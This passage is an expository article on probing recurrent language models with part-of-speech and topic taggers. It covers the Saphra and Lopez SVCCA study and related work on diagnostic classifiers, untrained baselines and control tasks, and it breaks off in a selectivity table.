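# Probing recurrent language models with part-of-speech taggers and document-topic classifiers

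## Recurrent language models and two ways of testing their layers

Given the words so far, a language model computes a probability for every word that could come next. Training adjusts its parameters so that the words that do come next in the training text receive higher probability. This training uses no labels for parts of speech or topics, but good prediction seems to require information about both. For example, a plural noun is far more likely than a preposition after "these", and the word "cat" is more likely in an article about pets than in one about trains. Researchers have therefore looked for such information inside trained language models, often using a tagger, a second and usually smaller model that predicts a linguistic label for each word.

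Most of this work examined models after training had finished. In *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, Saphra and Lopez (2019), at the University of Edinburgh, studied when during training the information appears. They compared one recurrent language model, at each stage of its training, with taggers for part of speech (noun, verb, preposition and so on) and for topic, which they defined as the Wikipedia article a word came from. Earlier studies had found part of speech in the lower layers of multi-layer networks and more contextual categories in higher layers, and other work had found that lower layers settle earlier in training, so there was reason to expect the model to learn part of speech first. Saphra and Lopez concluded that their model learned part of speech early and topic later.

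The study exists in several versions. Saphra and Lopez (2018) published a three-page paper, *Language Models Learn POS First*, at the BlackboxNLP workshop in Brussels on 1 November 2018. That same month they posted a longer paper as a preprint (Saphra and Lopez, 2018). They revised it in February and April 2019 and published it that June at NAACL, the conference of the North American Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics, in Minneapolis. Saphra's doctoral thesis, *Training Dynamics of Neural Language Models* (2021), reprints the February 2019 version as a chapter, with a new introduction and some later comments.

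### From a word to a prediction

N-gram models, an older type of language model, store a table of short word sequences and how often each occurred in the training text. They use only a fixed number of preceding words to predict the next one. Researchers still compare newer models against n-grams. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, a 2025 paper, reports that neural language models of different designs go through similar phases in training, and that their predictions come to follow the statistics of longer and longer n-grams.

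A recurrent network has no such table and no fixed cut-off. It reads text one word at a time, combining each new word with its state, a set of vectors carried over from the previous step. The network in the Edinburgh study is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent design that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997. Most large-scale language models now use transformers, but the LSTM is convenient here because its state passes through the text in one direction and can be inspected directly.

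Let $x_t$ be the word at position $t$. The model that Saphra and Lopez trained goes from $x_t$ to a prediction of $x_{t+1}$ in four steps:

$$
\begin{aligned}
h^e_t &= \mathrm{embedding}(x_t) && (1)\\
c^1_t,\, h^1_t &= \mathrm{LSTM}_1(h^e_t,\, c^1_{t-1},\, h^1_{t-1}) && (2)\\
c^2_t,\, h^2_t &= \mathrm{LSTM}_2(h^1_t,\, c^2_{t-1},\, h^2_{t-1}) && (3)\\
\hat{x}_{t+1} &\sim \mathrm{softmax}(h^2_t) && (4)
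\end{aligned}
$$

Step (1) is a lookup. The embedding layer holds one vector for each word in the vocabulary, and training adjusts those vectors along with everything else. In step (2) the first recurrent layer takes in the embedding together with its own output $h^1_{t-1}$ and its own memory cell $c^1_{t-1}$ from the previous word. Step (3) repeats the operation one level up, with the first layer's output as the input. In step (4) the model multiplies $h^2_t$ by a weight matrix, which the equation leaves implicit, to get a score $s_w$ for every word $w$ in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

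$$
P(x_{t+1}=w \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)=\frac{e^{s_w}}{\sum_v e^{s_v}}
$$

The three vectors $h^e_t$, $h^1_t$ and $h^2_t$ are the layer representations at position $t$. All the testing concerns them.

Inside an LSTM layer, three "gates" regulate what the cell keeps. With $u_t$ for the vector coming into the layer, the operations are

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f u_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f)\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i u_t + V_i h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
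o_t &= \sigma(W_o u_t + V_o h_{t-1} + b_o)\\
\tilde{c}_t &= \tanh(W_c u_t + V_c h_{t-1} + b_c)\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. (The version in Saphra's thesis lacks the tanh on the fourth line, which is standard.) The function $\sigma$ squeezes each number into the range between 0 and 1, so the gates act as dials. Where an entry of the forget gate $f_t$ is close to 1, the old content of the cell carries over almost intact; where it is close to 0, the old content disappears. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much new material $\tilde{c}_t$ enters the cell, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell shows in $h_t$.

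Unrolling equation (2) shows which words a state depends on. The vector $h^1_3$ is a function of $x_3$, $h^1_2$ and $c^1_2$. In turn, $h^1_2$ and $c^1_2$ are functions of $x_2$, $h^1_1$ and $c^1_1$, and these last two are computed from $x_1$ and a starting state. So $h^1_t$ depends on all of $x_1,\dots,x_t$, and $h^2_t$ does too, since its input is $h^1_t$. The embedding $h^e_t$ depends only on $x_t$, so the word "live" has the same embedding in "these cats live in that house", where it is a verb, as in "a live recording", where it is an adjective. A classifier that receives only the embedding must give both the same label, but one that receives $h^1_t$ can give them different labels because $h^1_t$ also depends on the preceding words.

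A state can depend on earlier words in this sense without retaining much information about them. The equations allow information about the first word to reach the hundredth, but a forget gate near zero at any step in between can erase it. How much survives depends on what the network has learned. This matters a good deal for topic, which may be evident only from a few content words some distance back.

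### The training run

Saphra and Lopez trained on English Wikipedia text, converted to lower case and split into tokens (words and punctuation marks). They used 70 percent of the text for training, 10 percent for development and 20 percent for testing. To limit the vocabulary, they discarded every sentence containing a word type that occurred fewer than 100 times, then replaced any word that still occurred fewer than 100 times in the training set with a single "unknown" token. The resulting training set had more than 227 million tokens and 20,000 word types, so the findings are about fairly common words. The filter also removed sentences from the middle of articles, so adjacent sentences in the filtered text may not have been adjacent on Wikipedia.

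Saphra and Lopez trained the model for 50 epochs, or passes through the training text, in batches of 40 sequences of 35 tokens each. They used ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters by a small step in the direction that lowers the prediction error. They clipped the gradients at 0.25 and used a dropout ratio of 0.2, which randomly suppresses a fifth of the units to discourage the model from memorising the training text. Whenever the loss on held-out text rose, they cut the step size to a quarter of its previous value. The model's test loss drops suddenly at these cuts, so a change in another measurement at the same moment may be due more to the optimiser than to anything about language.

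Such networks are usually trained so that an error at one word corrects the parameters only through the tokens of its own sequence, here at most 35, or a sentence or two. An article runs to thousands of words, so anything the model learns about topic must come from short stretches of text.

At the end of each epoch, Saphra and Lopez ran the model on the test text in inference mode (without further training) and recorded its vectors. This gave them snapshots of the same network, from nearly untrained to fully trained, to compare with the taggers.

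### Two labels for every word

The paper illustrates its labels with the sentence "These cats live in that house", supposedly from an article on pets. Two of the label sets describe part of speech, one coarsely and one finely.

| Word | Part of speech, coarse | Part of speech, fine | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| These | DET | DT | pets |
| cats | NOUN | NNS | pets |
| live | VERB | VBP | pets |
| in | ADP | IN | pets |
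| that | DET | DT | pets |
| house | NOUN | NN | pets |

DET marks a determiner and ADP an adposition, the class that includes prepositions. The fine tags distinguish the plural noun "cats" (NNS) from the singular "house" (NN), which the coarse set groups together. Saphra and Lopez also used semantic tags, which distinguish between words that share a part of speech. For example, a comma gets a different tag depending on whether it joins items, separates alternatives or sets off an apposition.

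Part-of-speech labels vary from word to word, and most words can be labeled correctly from the word alone. The topic label is the same for every word in an article, so in an article about pets, "in" is labeled "pets" just as "cats" is. Nothing about the word "in" suggests animals, so a tagger that labels it correctly must be using information from earlier in the text.

We must also choose which word's label to test for. Suppose the model has just read "cats". The vector $h^2_2$ then holds what the network has kept of "These cats", and the network uses it to predict the next word. We can test whether it carries the tag of the word just read, NOUN (current-tag prediction), or the tag of the next word, VERB (next-tag prediction). Most earlier studies had tested for information about the word just read or its context. Saphra and Lopez argued that a vector used to predict the next word should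 count as a prediction about that word's tag, so they made next-tag prediction their main test and used current-tag prediction as a comparison. For the article label, the choice makes almost no difference because the next word nearly always comes from the same article.

### Probing the vectors and comparing the vectors

A diagnostic classifier, or probe, is a separate classifier that predicts a label $y_t$ from a trained language model's vector $h_t$ at one chosen layer. To train it, the researcher runs the language model over labelled text while keeping the language model's parameters fixed. If the probe does well on new text, the label is decodable from that layer by a classifier of that kind. This does not show whether the language model uses the information to predict words.

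The taggers at the centre of the Edinburgh study work differently. They never receive the language model's vectors. Each one is a small recurrent network in its own right, and it starts from the words:

$$
\begin{aligned}
h^{e\prime}_t &= \mathrm{embedding}'(x_t) && (5)\\
c^{1\prime}_t,\, h^{1\prime}_t &= \mathrm{LSTM}'(h^{e\prime}_t,\, c^{1\prime}_{t-1},\, h^{1\prime}_{t-1}) && (6)\\
\hat{y}_{t+1} &\sim \mathrm{softmax}'(h^{1\prime}_t) && (7)
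\end{aligned}
$$

The primes mark parameters that only the tagger uses. Its equations are similar to the language model's, but it outputs a tag $y_{t+1}$ instead of a word and has one recurrent layer instead of two. A two-layer tagger would have matched the language model more closely, but Saphra and Lopez had little labelled text. The Wikipedia taggers had 665,000 training tokens, less than a third of one percent of what the language model had, and the single-layer version was more accurate at predicting topics.

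After training the tagger, they ran the tagger and the language model over the same test text, collected the vectors that each produced at every word, and measured the linear similarity of the two collections with SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis). They compared the tagger's embeddings with the language model's embeddings, and the tagger's single recurrent layer with each of the language model's two. This method assumes that if the language model encodes part of speech, its vectors should resemble those of a network trained only to tag part of speech. The assumption is contestable, since two networks that read the same words may resemble each other for other reasons.

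The two methods are easy to confuse because both involve a tagger and both produce a number for a layer of the language model. Saphra and Lopez did not train LSTMs on frozen activations, but a hasty reader could conclude that they did, because the workshop paper mentions earlier research that trained taggers on a model's activations and then says a page later that "Both taggers are single layer LSTMs". The notation in the February 2019 text, which is also the text in the thesis, is confusing too, because equations (5) to (7) use the same names for the tagger's functions as for the language model's, as if the two shared an embedding layer. The final version adds primes to distinguish them.

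The longer paper also contains a frozen-layer test, which adds to the confusion. To find out whether they needed a new method, Saphra and Lopez trained diagnostic classifiers on their language model's layers to predict the current tag and, separately, the next one. The classifiers were feedforward networks based on an earlier design by Belinkov and colleagues, with a layer using a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero, followed by a softmax over the tags. Such a classifier has no state and receives one vector at a time, so any context it uses must already be in that vector. The scores stayed fairly flat over training even as the language model changed, and Saphra and Lopez relied on SVCCA for the rest of the paper.

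The meaning of an accuracy figure therefore depends on which model produced it. A diagnostic classifier's accuracy is evidence about the layer it was trained on. Saphra and Lopez also report accuracies for the separately trained taggers, including 93 percent for the coarse part of speech of the current word. That figure measures how well a one-layer LSTM can tag Wikipedia text and does not depend on the language model.

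## Training a tagger on a frozen layer

Training and testing diagnostic classifiers on a language model's layers takes five steps:

1. Split the labelled text into training, development and test parts.
2. Run the language model over all of it and store the vector $h^\ell_t$ that layer $\ell$ produces at each word.
3. Train a classifier to predict the label $y_t$ from $h^\ell_t$ on the training part, changing only the classifier's own parameters. Stop when the loss on the development part no longer falls.
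4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on the test part.
5. Start again with a fresh classifier for the next layer.

The loss in step 3 is usually cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the classifier gives to the correct label:

$$
L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log P_\theta\big(y_t \mid h^\ell_t\big)
$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights and $N$ for the number of training words. If training also changed the language model's weights, the layer would adapt to tagging, and the score would measure the adapted network, not the original. For next-tag prediction, $y_{t+1}$ replaces $y_t$ and everything else stays the same.

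The simplest classifier is a linear probe, which computes one weighted sum of the vector's entries for each tag:

$$
P(y_t \mid h_t) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t + b)
$$

A feedforward probe puts a hidden layer in between:

$$
P(y_t \mid h_t) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h_t + b_1) + b_2\big)
$$

The linear probe can separate two tags only with a flat boundary through the space of vectors, while the feedforward probe can bend the boundary. The feedforward probe also has more parameters. For vectors of 500 numbers and 42 tags, a linear probe has 21,042 parameters, and a feedforward probe with 500 hidden units has 271,542.

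*What do your logits know?* (2026) describes probes as typically linear and treats their accuracy as a measure of how accessible information is, not whether the network relies on it. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), recurrent networks read short sequences of numbers, and a separate linear probe for each of six positions was trained to recover the number at that position from the network's final state. The probes were almost perfect on plain recurrent networks but did worse at some positions on LSTMs and GRUs, which are gated designs. The lower accuracy could mean either that a gate erased the number or that the network stored it in a form that no weighted sum can recover.

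### Part of speech in translation networks

Saphra and Lopez's probe of their language model follows the one in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?* (Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues, 2017), a study of networks trained to translate. Such a network has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. In this study, both were two-layer LSTMs with vectors of 500 numbers, trained on text from TED talks. Belinkov and colleagues trained networks to translate Arabic, German, French and Czech into English, and Arabic into Hebrew and German. They then froze each network and trained a feedforward probe on its vectors, with a hidden layer as wide as the vectors.

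Published corpora supplied gold-standard tags for Arabic and German, and existing taggers labelled the TED talks automatically in all four source languages. With English as the target language, the probes' accuracy on the automatic tags was 89.6 percent for Arabic, 93.5 for German, 94.6 for French and 75.7 for Czech. These accuracies are not comparable across languages because the tag sets differ in size. Czech, which has the lowest accuracy, has 368 tags, while French has only 33. The automatic tags can also be wrong, and a probe that reproduces a tagger's mistake is scored as correct.

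Scores on gold tags were lower, at 80.3 percent for Arabic and 87.7 percent for German. Unfamiliar words probably account for most of the drop. The gold-tagged texts are different from those used to train the translation networks, and a network that looks up whole words has no useful vector for words missing from its training data. When Belinkov and colleagues trained networks that build each word's vector from its letters, the gap between scores on automatic and gold tags shrank from 9.3 points to 1.7 in Arabic and nearly vanished in German. The Edinburgh language model also looks up whole words, but its vocabulary filter had already removed the rare ones.

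The comparison between layers had the most influence on later work. Layer 0 in the table is the word's vector before it enters the encoder, so it contains no context. All figures are percentages of automatically assigned part-of-speech tags that the probe predicted correctly.

| Source language and input | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, whole words | 91.1 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
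| French, whole words | 92.1 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Czech, whole words | 76.3 | 77.0 | 75.7 |
| German, letters | 92.0 | 95.2 | 94.6 |
| French, letters | 92.9 | 95.9 | 95.6 |
| Czech, letters | 78.3 | 79.1 | 80.6 |

The first layer beats layer 0 in every row, as expected if it adds context. It also beats the second layer in five of the six rows, although the margin for German words is only a tenth of a point. In the letter-based Czech network, the second layer wins by 1.5 points, so the result is better read as a tendency than as the consistent pattern the paper describes.

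Adding a second layer nevertheless improved translation. For Arabic to Hebrew, two-layer networks scored 1.11 points higher than one-layer networks on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. With letter-based input, the gain was 0.56 points. Belinkov and colleagues suggested that lower layers mainly represent the structure of words and higher layers their meaning. This was a guess in 2017, because the paper tested part of speech and morphology (features such as case, number and tense) but not meaning.

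Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2019) used the same procedure in *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models*, but added Russian and trained probes on syntactic relations, semantic tags and semantic relations as well as part of speech. Probes for part of speech and morphology again did best on lower layers, while probes for word meaning and relations between distant words did better on higher ones.

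In a 2017 comparison, tagging accuracy was 89.3 percent with vectors from a network trained to reproduce its German input and 93.5 percent with vectors from one trained to translate German into English. Belinkov and colleagues checked the quality of the copying in Arabic and found that the network reproduced its input almost perfectly, yet its vectors were still worse for tagging. A network can therefore do its task well without producing vectors that separate parts of speech well. Findings about translation may not carry over to language models, since a network trained to predict the next word may arrange the same information differently.

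The second result comes from the decoder, which resembles a language model because it predicts one word after another. In the English-to-German network, probes on the decoder's vectors identified the current word's tag 94.3 percent of the time but the next word's tag only 53.6 percent. Belinkov and colleagues concluded that the vector cannot be used to predict the next tag, and that most of the choice of the next word happens in the final softmax layer.

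This conclusion seems too strong. The softmax layer computes its word probabilities from that same vector, and adding up the probabilities of all the nouns would give a probability that the next word is a noun. The vector must therefore contain whatever the network can predict about the next tag, even if a small probe cannot get it out. Some of the shortfall is also just uncertainty about what comes next. The separately trained taggers of Saphra and Lopez, which had no other job, predicted the next coarse tag correctly only half the time. (A decoder has an advantage over them, since it can consult the source sentence.)

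### When the probe is itself an LSTM

Belinkov and colleagues decided against using an LSTM as the classifier because they wanted to assess the vectors that the translation network had learned. They also tried a linear probe, which gave lower scores but similar trends.

To see what is wrong with an LSTM here, compare what the two kinds of probe receive. A linear or feedforward probe gets one vector and must decide on the label from that. An LSTM probe has a state $s_t$ of its own:

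$$
s_t = \mathrm{LSTM}_{\text{probe}}(h_t,\, s_{t-1}), \qquad P(y_t \mid h_1,\dots,h_t) = \mathrm{softmax}(W s_t + b)
$$

(The memory cell is left out for brevity.) The tagger learns during training how to combine every vector up to position $t$ into a prediction, so it can compute information about the context that no single vector contains.

The word "report" is a noun in "the report" and a verb in "they report". Suppose a layer stores only the identity of the current word, so that $h_t = e(x_t)$ for some fixed table of vectors $e$. A per-word probe on that layer has to give the same answer in both phrases. If "report" is a noun in 700 of its 1,000 occurrences in the training text, the best the probe can do is give "noun" a probability of 0.7 every time. Its most likely tag is then right for the 700 nouns and wrong for the 300 verbs, and adding hidden units to the probe won't help.

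An LSTM probe on the same layer can get nearly all of them right. One entry of its memory cell is enough to show how:

- When the probe reads $e(\text{the})$, the input gate opens and writes a value near $+1$ into the entry. When it reads $e(\text{they})$, it writes a value near $-1$.
- When it reads $e(\text{report})$, the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0, so the value survives.
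- With the output gate open, the entry shows as $\tanh(\pm 1) \approx \pm 0.76$. If the output weights multiply it by $5$ for "noun" and by $-5$ for "verb", the two scores differ by 7.6, and the correct tag gets a probability of about 0.9995.

The layer still contains no information about "the" or "they" at the position of "report", so the probe did the disambiguation. A researcher would be wrong to conclude from the probe's high accuracy that the layer distinguishes the noun "report" from the verb.

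In the Edinburgh experiments, the separately trained tagger, also a one-layer LSTM, reached its 93 percent from word identity alone. An LSTM probe trained on a similar amount of labelled text could do roughly as well on any layer from which it can recover the current word, including the embedding layer. Its scores would then be weak evidence of what the recurrent layers contribute.

If a per-word probe in the same example labels "report" correctly after both "the" and "they" when it receives $h^1_t$, but not when it receives $h^e_t$, then the first recurrent layer must have carried information forward from the previous word. The layer may mark "report" as a noun, or it may only hold traces of "the" and "report" that the probe combines. Either way, the tag is decodable, which means only that the vector contains the information needed to recover it. Researchers use untrained networks and arbitrary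 labels to check separately how much of the probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself.

### Linear, feedforward and LSTM probes on the same vectors

In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) used the difference between the probes as a measurement. One of their networks was ELMo, which joins the outputs of two LSTM language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left. They ran linear probes on its layers for a wide range of tasks. On some tasks, the linear probe performed much worse than the best dedicated systems. This could mean that the vectors lacked the information or that the probe was too weak to extract it.

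To separate the two, they trained a feedforward probe and an LSTM probe with nearly the same number of parameters, the LSTM having slightly fewer. If a vector holds the information in a complicated form, both should improve on the linear probe by about the same amount. If the information is missing from the single vector but can be worked out from its neighbours, the LSTM should score higher than the feedforward probe. They also trained a much larger bidirectional LSTM to estimate the best score attainable. The table gives the results for two tasks: finding words that need correcting, and naming the phrase three levels above a word in the sentence's syntactic tree (its "great-grandparent").

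| Probe | Grammatical errors | Great-grandparent phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 29.37 | 67.50 |
| Feedforward, 1,024 hidden units | 47.45 | 78.80 |
| LSTM, 200 units, then linear | 48.90 | 84.96 |
| Large bidirectional LSTM, then feedforward | 48.34 | 90.38 |

For grammatical errors, the feedforward and LSTM probes scored within 1.5 points of each other, and the large network did no better. Liu and colleagues concluded that the vectors contained the necessary information but the linear probe lacked the capacity to extract it. They found the same for named entities (names of people, places and organisations). For the great-grandparent task, the LSTM scored 6.2 points higher than the feedforward probe, and Liu and colleagues concluded that ELMo's vectors do not capture the information the task requires. They drew the same conclusion for identifying the phrases that a word such as "and" joins,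 where the linear probe scored 38.72 and the large network 87.07.

The first conclusion is safer, because a feedforward probe can succeed on one vector only if the information is in it. When an LSTM does better than a feedforward probe, we learn only that the neighbouring vectors make the task easier for a classifier of that size. Even in the great-grandparent task, replacing the linear probe with the feedforward one added 11.3 points, almost twice as much as the LSTM then added. Much of the information was evidently in the single vectors, in a form that a linear probe could not use.

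Liu and colleagues did not include part of speech in this comparison, and had little reason to. A linear probe on ELMo's first recurrent layer tagged the Penn Treebank, a standard newspaper corpus, with 97.26 percent accuracy, while the best dedicated tagger without pretraining reached 97.96. The probe scored 93.31 on layer 0, which builds each word's vector from its letters without using the surrounding words, so context adds only about four points. Context can help less in a language model that reads from left to right, such as the Edinburgh one, because some ambiguous words depend on what follows them, which the model has not yet processed.

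The layers ranked in the same order as in most of the translation networks. The second recurrent layer scored 96.45, below the first, and in a four-layer version of ELMo accuracy fell steadily from 97.31 at the first layer to 96.44 at the fourth. Liu and colleagues explained the decline differently from Belinkov and colleagues. They trained a new softmax on each layer to predict the neighbouring words, and found that higher LSTM layers were better at this and worse at most of the linguistic tasks. They argued that higher layers specialise in the task the network was trained on, and contain information about meaning only where it helps with that task.

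ELMo's results on semantic tags support this account, at least for language models. If higher layers were generally devoted to meaning, a probe should predict these tags better there, but the linear probe scored 93.82 on the first recurrent layer and 92.41 on the second. The 2019 translation results support the opposite view, but the two sets of networks differ in training task and data, so neither result refutes the other. So in the Edinburgh study, a drop in tagging accuracy from the first layer to the second would not by itself show that the second layer represents topic instead.

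### Probes on transformers and newer recurrent networks

Probing has since moved largely to transformers. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review, coded the outcomes of 147 probing studies of syntax and found that 85 percent reported recovering syntactic information. Success rates hardly varied between syntactic phenomena, although tests of the models' behaviour showed that some were clearly harder than others. Publication bias may explain part of the high rate. But probing succeeds so often, on easy and hard phenomena alike, that its success is weak evidence of what a model has mastered.

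Part of speech is still a common target. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) passed the vectors from every layer of a large language model through a sparse autoencoder, then trained binary probes on the resulting features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each vector as a long list of features, most of them zero. The paper reports that part-of-speech structure stays broadly the same from early to late layers but is redistributed with depth. This pattern is flatter than the early peak in LSTMs, but the methods differ, so the results are hard to compare directly.

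Recurrent networks have also returned in new forms. Mamba, which Gu and Dao introduced in 2023, updates its state with a linear rule whose matrices depend on the current input:

$$
h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t u_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t
$$

Here $u_t$ is the input at position $t$, $h_t$ is the state, and $y_t$ is the output read from the state, not a label. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) trained feedforward probes on a frozen Mamba network with 130 million parameters. The probes classified whole sentences rather than parts of speech, but the results show how much can depend on which vector a probe receives.

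One task was to judge whether a sentence is acceptable English. Wagh and Singh scored the probes with the Matthews correlation, which is 0 for a classifier that always gives the same answer and 1 for a perfect one. Probes on the averaged outputs reached 0.253. Probes on the final raw state scored 0 in all three runs, and in the run they inspected, the probe labeled all 1,043 test sentences acceptable, including the 322 that were not. They found that the raw states for different sentences point in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9999 (1 means an identical direction), and argued that the probe was in effect receiving the same input every time.

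Wagh and Singh's other results do not fit this explanation very well. On a sentiment task with two roughly balanced classes, a probe on the same kind of raw state was 79 percent accurate in a single run, which would be impossible if its input were constant. Outputs taken at every 32nd word also had an average similarity of 0.9999 across sentence pairs, yet probes on such vectors scored 0.246 on the acceptability task. Very small differences between vectors can evidently carry usable information. Wagh and Singh also averaged each raw state over one of its two dimensions before giving it to the probe, which may have removed some of that information.

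In an LSTM layer, a probe can also be trained on either the memory cell $c_t$ or the output $h_t$. Saphra and Lopez probed the outputs. If a probe cannot predict the topic from $h_t$, the cell may still store it for use at a later word.

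## How much of the score comes from the classifier itself

Even a per-word probe can learn a lot during its own training. With enough labelled text, it can memorise that "house" is usually a noun and "these" a determiner. To do this it only needs vectors that differ from word to word, which even an untrained network provides. An accuracy of 95 percent is therefore hard to interpret until we know what the same probe scores on an untrained network, or on labels unrelated to grammar.

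### Untrained networks

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared training tasks while holding the data and network size constant. They trained LSTMs to predict the next word, to translate English into German, to predict a neighbouring sentence (skip-thought) and to reproduce their own input. They used between 1 million and 63 million training sentences, but no more than 5 million for translation. They also included an untrained LSTM with random weights between −0.1 and 0.1.

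They then froze each network and trained a feedforward probe with 1,000 hidden units to predict the 45 part-of-speech tags of the Penn Treebank. They trained the probe on all the labelled sentences, on 10 percent, and on 1 percent (about 400 sentences). They also compared it with a lookup that gives each word its most frequent tag in the labelled training text.

The table gives the percentage of correct tags. Both language models learned from 63 million sentences. The forward model reads from left to right, and the bidirectional one reads in both directions, like ELMo.

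| Source of the prediction | All labels | 10% of labels | 1% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word lookup | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 |
| Untrained LSTM, embeddings | 90.2 | 88.3 | 79.1 |
| Untrained LSTM, first recurrent layer | 93.7 | 90.5 | 74.5 |
| Forward language model, embeddings | 90.6 | 90.2 | 89.4 |
| Forward language model, first recurrent layer | 95.4 | 94.4 | 93.3 |
| Bidirectional language model, first recurrent layer | 96.7 | 96.0 | 94.8 |

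With all the labels, the lookup is right 89.9 percent of the time, so about nine-tenths of the task requires only knowing the word. The untrained LSTM adds 3.8 points. Its weights reflect nothing about English grammar, so the probe itself must have learned what particular combinations of neighbouring words imply about the tag. Training the LSTM as a forward language model adds another 1.7 points. More than two-thirds of the language model's 5.5-point lead over the lookup can therefore be achieved without training the language model.

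With 1 percent of the labels, the untrained LSTM falls to 74.5, which is 7.3 points below the lookup. The forward language model loses only 2.1 points and scores 18.8 points above the untrained LSTM. Its vectors evidently make the tags much easier to learn, an advantage that barely shows when the labelled set is large.

Much of that advantage is already present in the embeddings. With all the labels, trained and untrained embeddings score almost the same, but with 1 percent of the labels, the trained ones score 10.3 points higher. A small labelled sample leaves out many of the words in the test text. If training has given similar embeddings to words that occur in similar places, the probe can tag a noun that wasn't in the sample because its vector resembles those of nouns that were. The probe can't do this with untrained embeddings because their vectors are random.

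The equations for the LSTM show how a random network can pass on context. Zhang and Bowman set its biases to zero, and with such small weights the values entering the gates also stay close to zero. Since $\sigma(0)=0.5$, every gate is about half open, and the memory cell becomes approximately

$$
c_t \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c_{t-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(W_c u_t + V_c h_{t-1})
$$

The current word enters the cell at about half strength, and its direct contribution falls to roughly a quarter one step later and an eighth the step after that. The vector is a fading mixture of the last few words, each scrambled by the same random matrix, and a probe with enough examples can learn to unscramble it. With few examples, the mixing lowers the score. At 1 percent of the labels, the probe scores 79.1 on the untrained embeddings but only 74.5 on the untrained recurrent layer, where traces of neighbouring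 words obscure the current one.

Zhang and Bowman tested this explanation directly by training probes to identify a nearby word from the vector at one position, choosing among about 1,000 fairly common words. Probes on the untrained LSTM did better than probes on any trained one. Trained networks therefore keep less of the exact wording but allow better tagging, so their advantage in tagging cannot come from a better record of the neighbouring words. The test also shows that the untrained LSTM's vectors held the information its probes would need to memorise word combinations. Memorising would produce the steep drop seen with fewer labels, but the test does not prove that it happened.

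With all the labels, networks trained to reproduce their input reached at most 93.1 percent, less than the baseline network with random weights. Zhang and Bowman originally asked which training task works best, and language modelling was clearly the best. A bidirectional language model trained on 1 million sentences scored 96.4 percent, ahead of translation models trained on 5 million (96.0) and skip-thought models trained on 63 million (95.6).

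### What the forward model cannot see

The comparison between the untrained LSTM and the forward language model is not quite fair. The untrained LSTM seems to have been bidirectional, like the translation encoders, so its vectors also depended on the words to the right, which the forward model could not use. Training therefore probably adds more than the 1.7 points between them. The bidirectional language model is a closer match for the untrained LSTM, and it leads by three points.

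Zhang and Bowman's other task, combinatory categorial grammar (CCG) supertagging, shows how much the context to a word's right can matter. Each word gets one of 1,327 "supertags", which state which phrases it combines with and on which side. In "Soon she was running the office", "running" has the supertag (S\NP)/NP, which means it needs a noun phrase to its right and then another to its left to complete a sentence. After "Soon she was running", a left-to-right reader can't yet know whether an object will follow.

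With all the labels, the lookup scored 71.6 on supertags, the forward language model 84.9, the untrained LSTM 85.4 and the bidirectional language model 93.1. Training a language model very likely teaches it some syntax above the level of the word, even though the forward model scored no higher than the untrained LSTM here. The bidirectional model scored well above the untrained LSTM. With 1 percent of the labels, the forward model did too, scoring 76.2 against about 61, even though the untrained LSTM had context from both sides.

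The right baseline for the Edinburgh language model would be an untrained LSTM that also reads only from left to right. Zhang and Bowman do not report one, but their results may still explain why the scores of Saphra and Lopez's diagnostic classifiers changed so little over training. If a probe with plenty of labels does nearly as well on random weights as on trained ones, its accuracy can rise only slightly as the language model learns.

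Claims about layers also need a baseline of this kind. Belinkov and colleagues had found that the lower layers of translation networks did better at part-of-speech tagging. In Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM, the first recurrent layer also did better, scoring 93.7 against 90.5 for the second. They concluded that the advantage of lower layers may come from stacking LSTM layers and not from anything the networks learn. Training nearly closed the gap in their forward language models, where the two layers were never more than 0.2 points apart with all the labels.

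### Arbitrary labels and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained network and changed the labels instead. For each word type they drew a tag at random, in roughly the proportions of the real tags, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. "Report" might become a preposition everywhere and "these" a plural noun. No network could have learned these labels from ordinary text. To predict them, a probe must recognise each word and memorise its tag. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and define

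$$
\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real tags} - \text{accuracy on arbitrary tags}
$$

They trained several probes on ELMo's first recurrent layer, using the Penn Treebank. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Probe | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Feedforward, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
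| Feedforward, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

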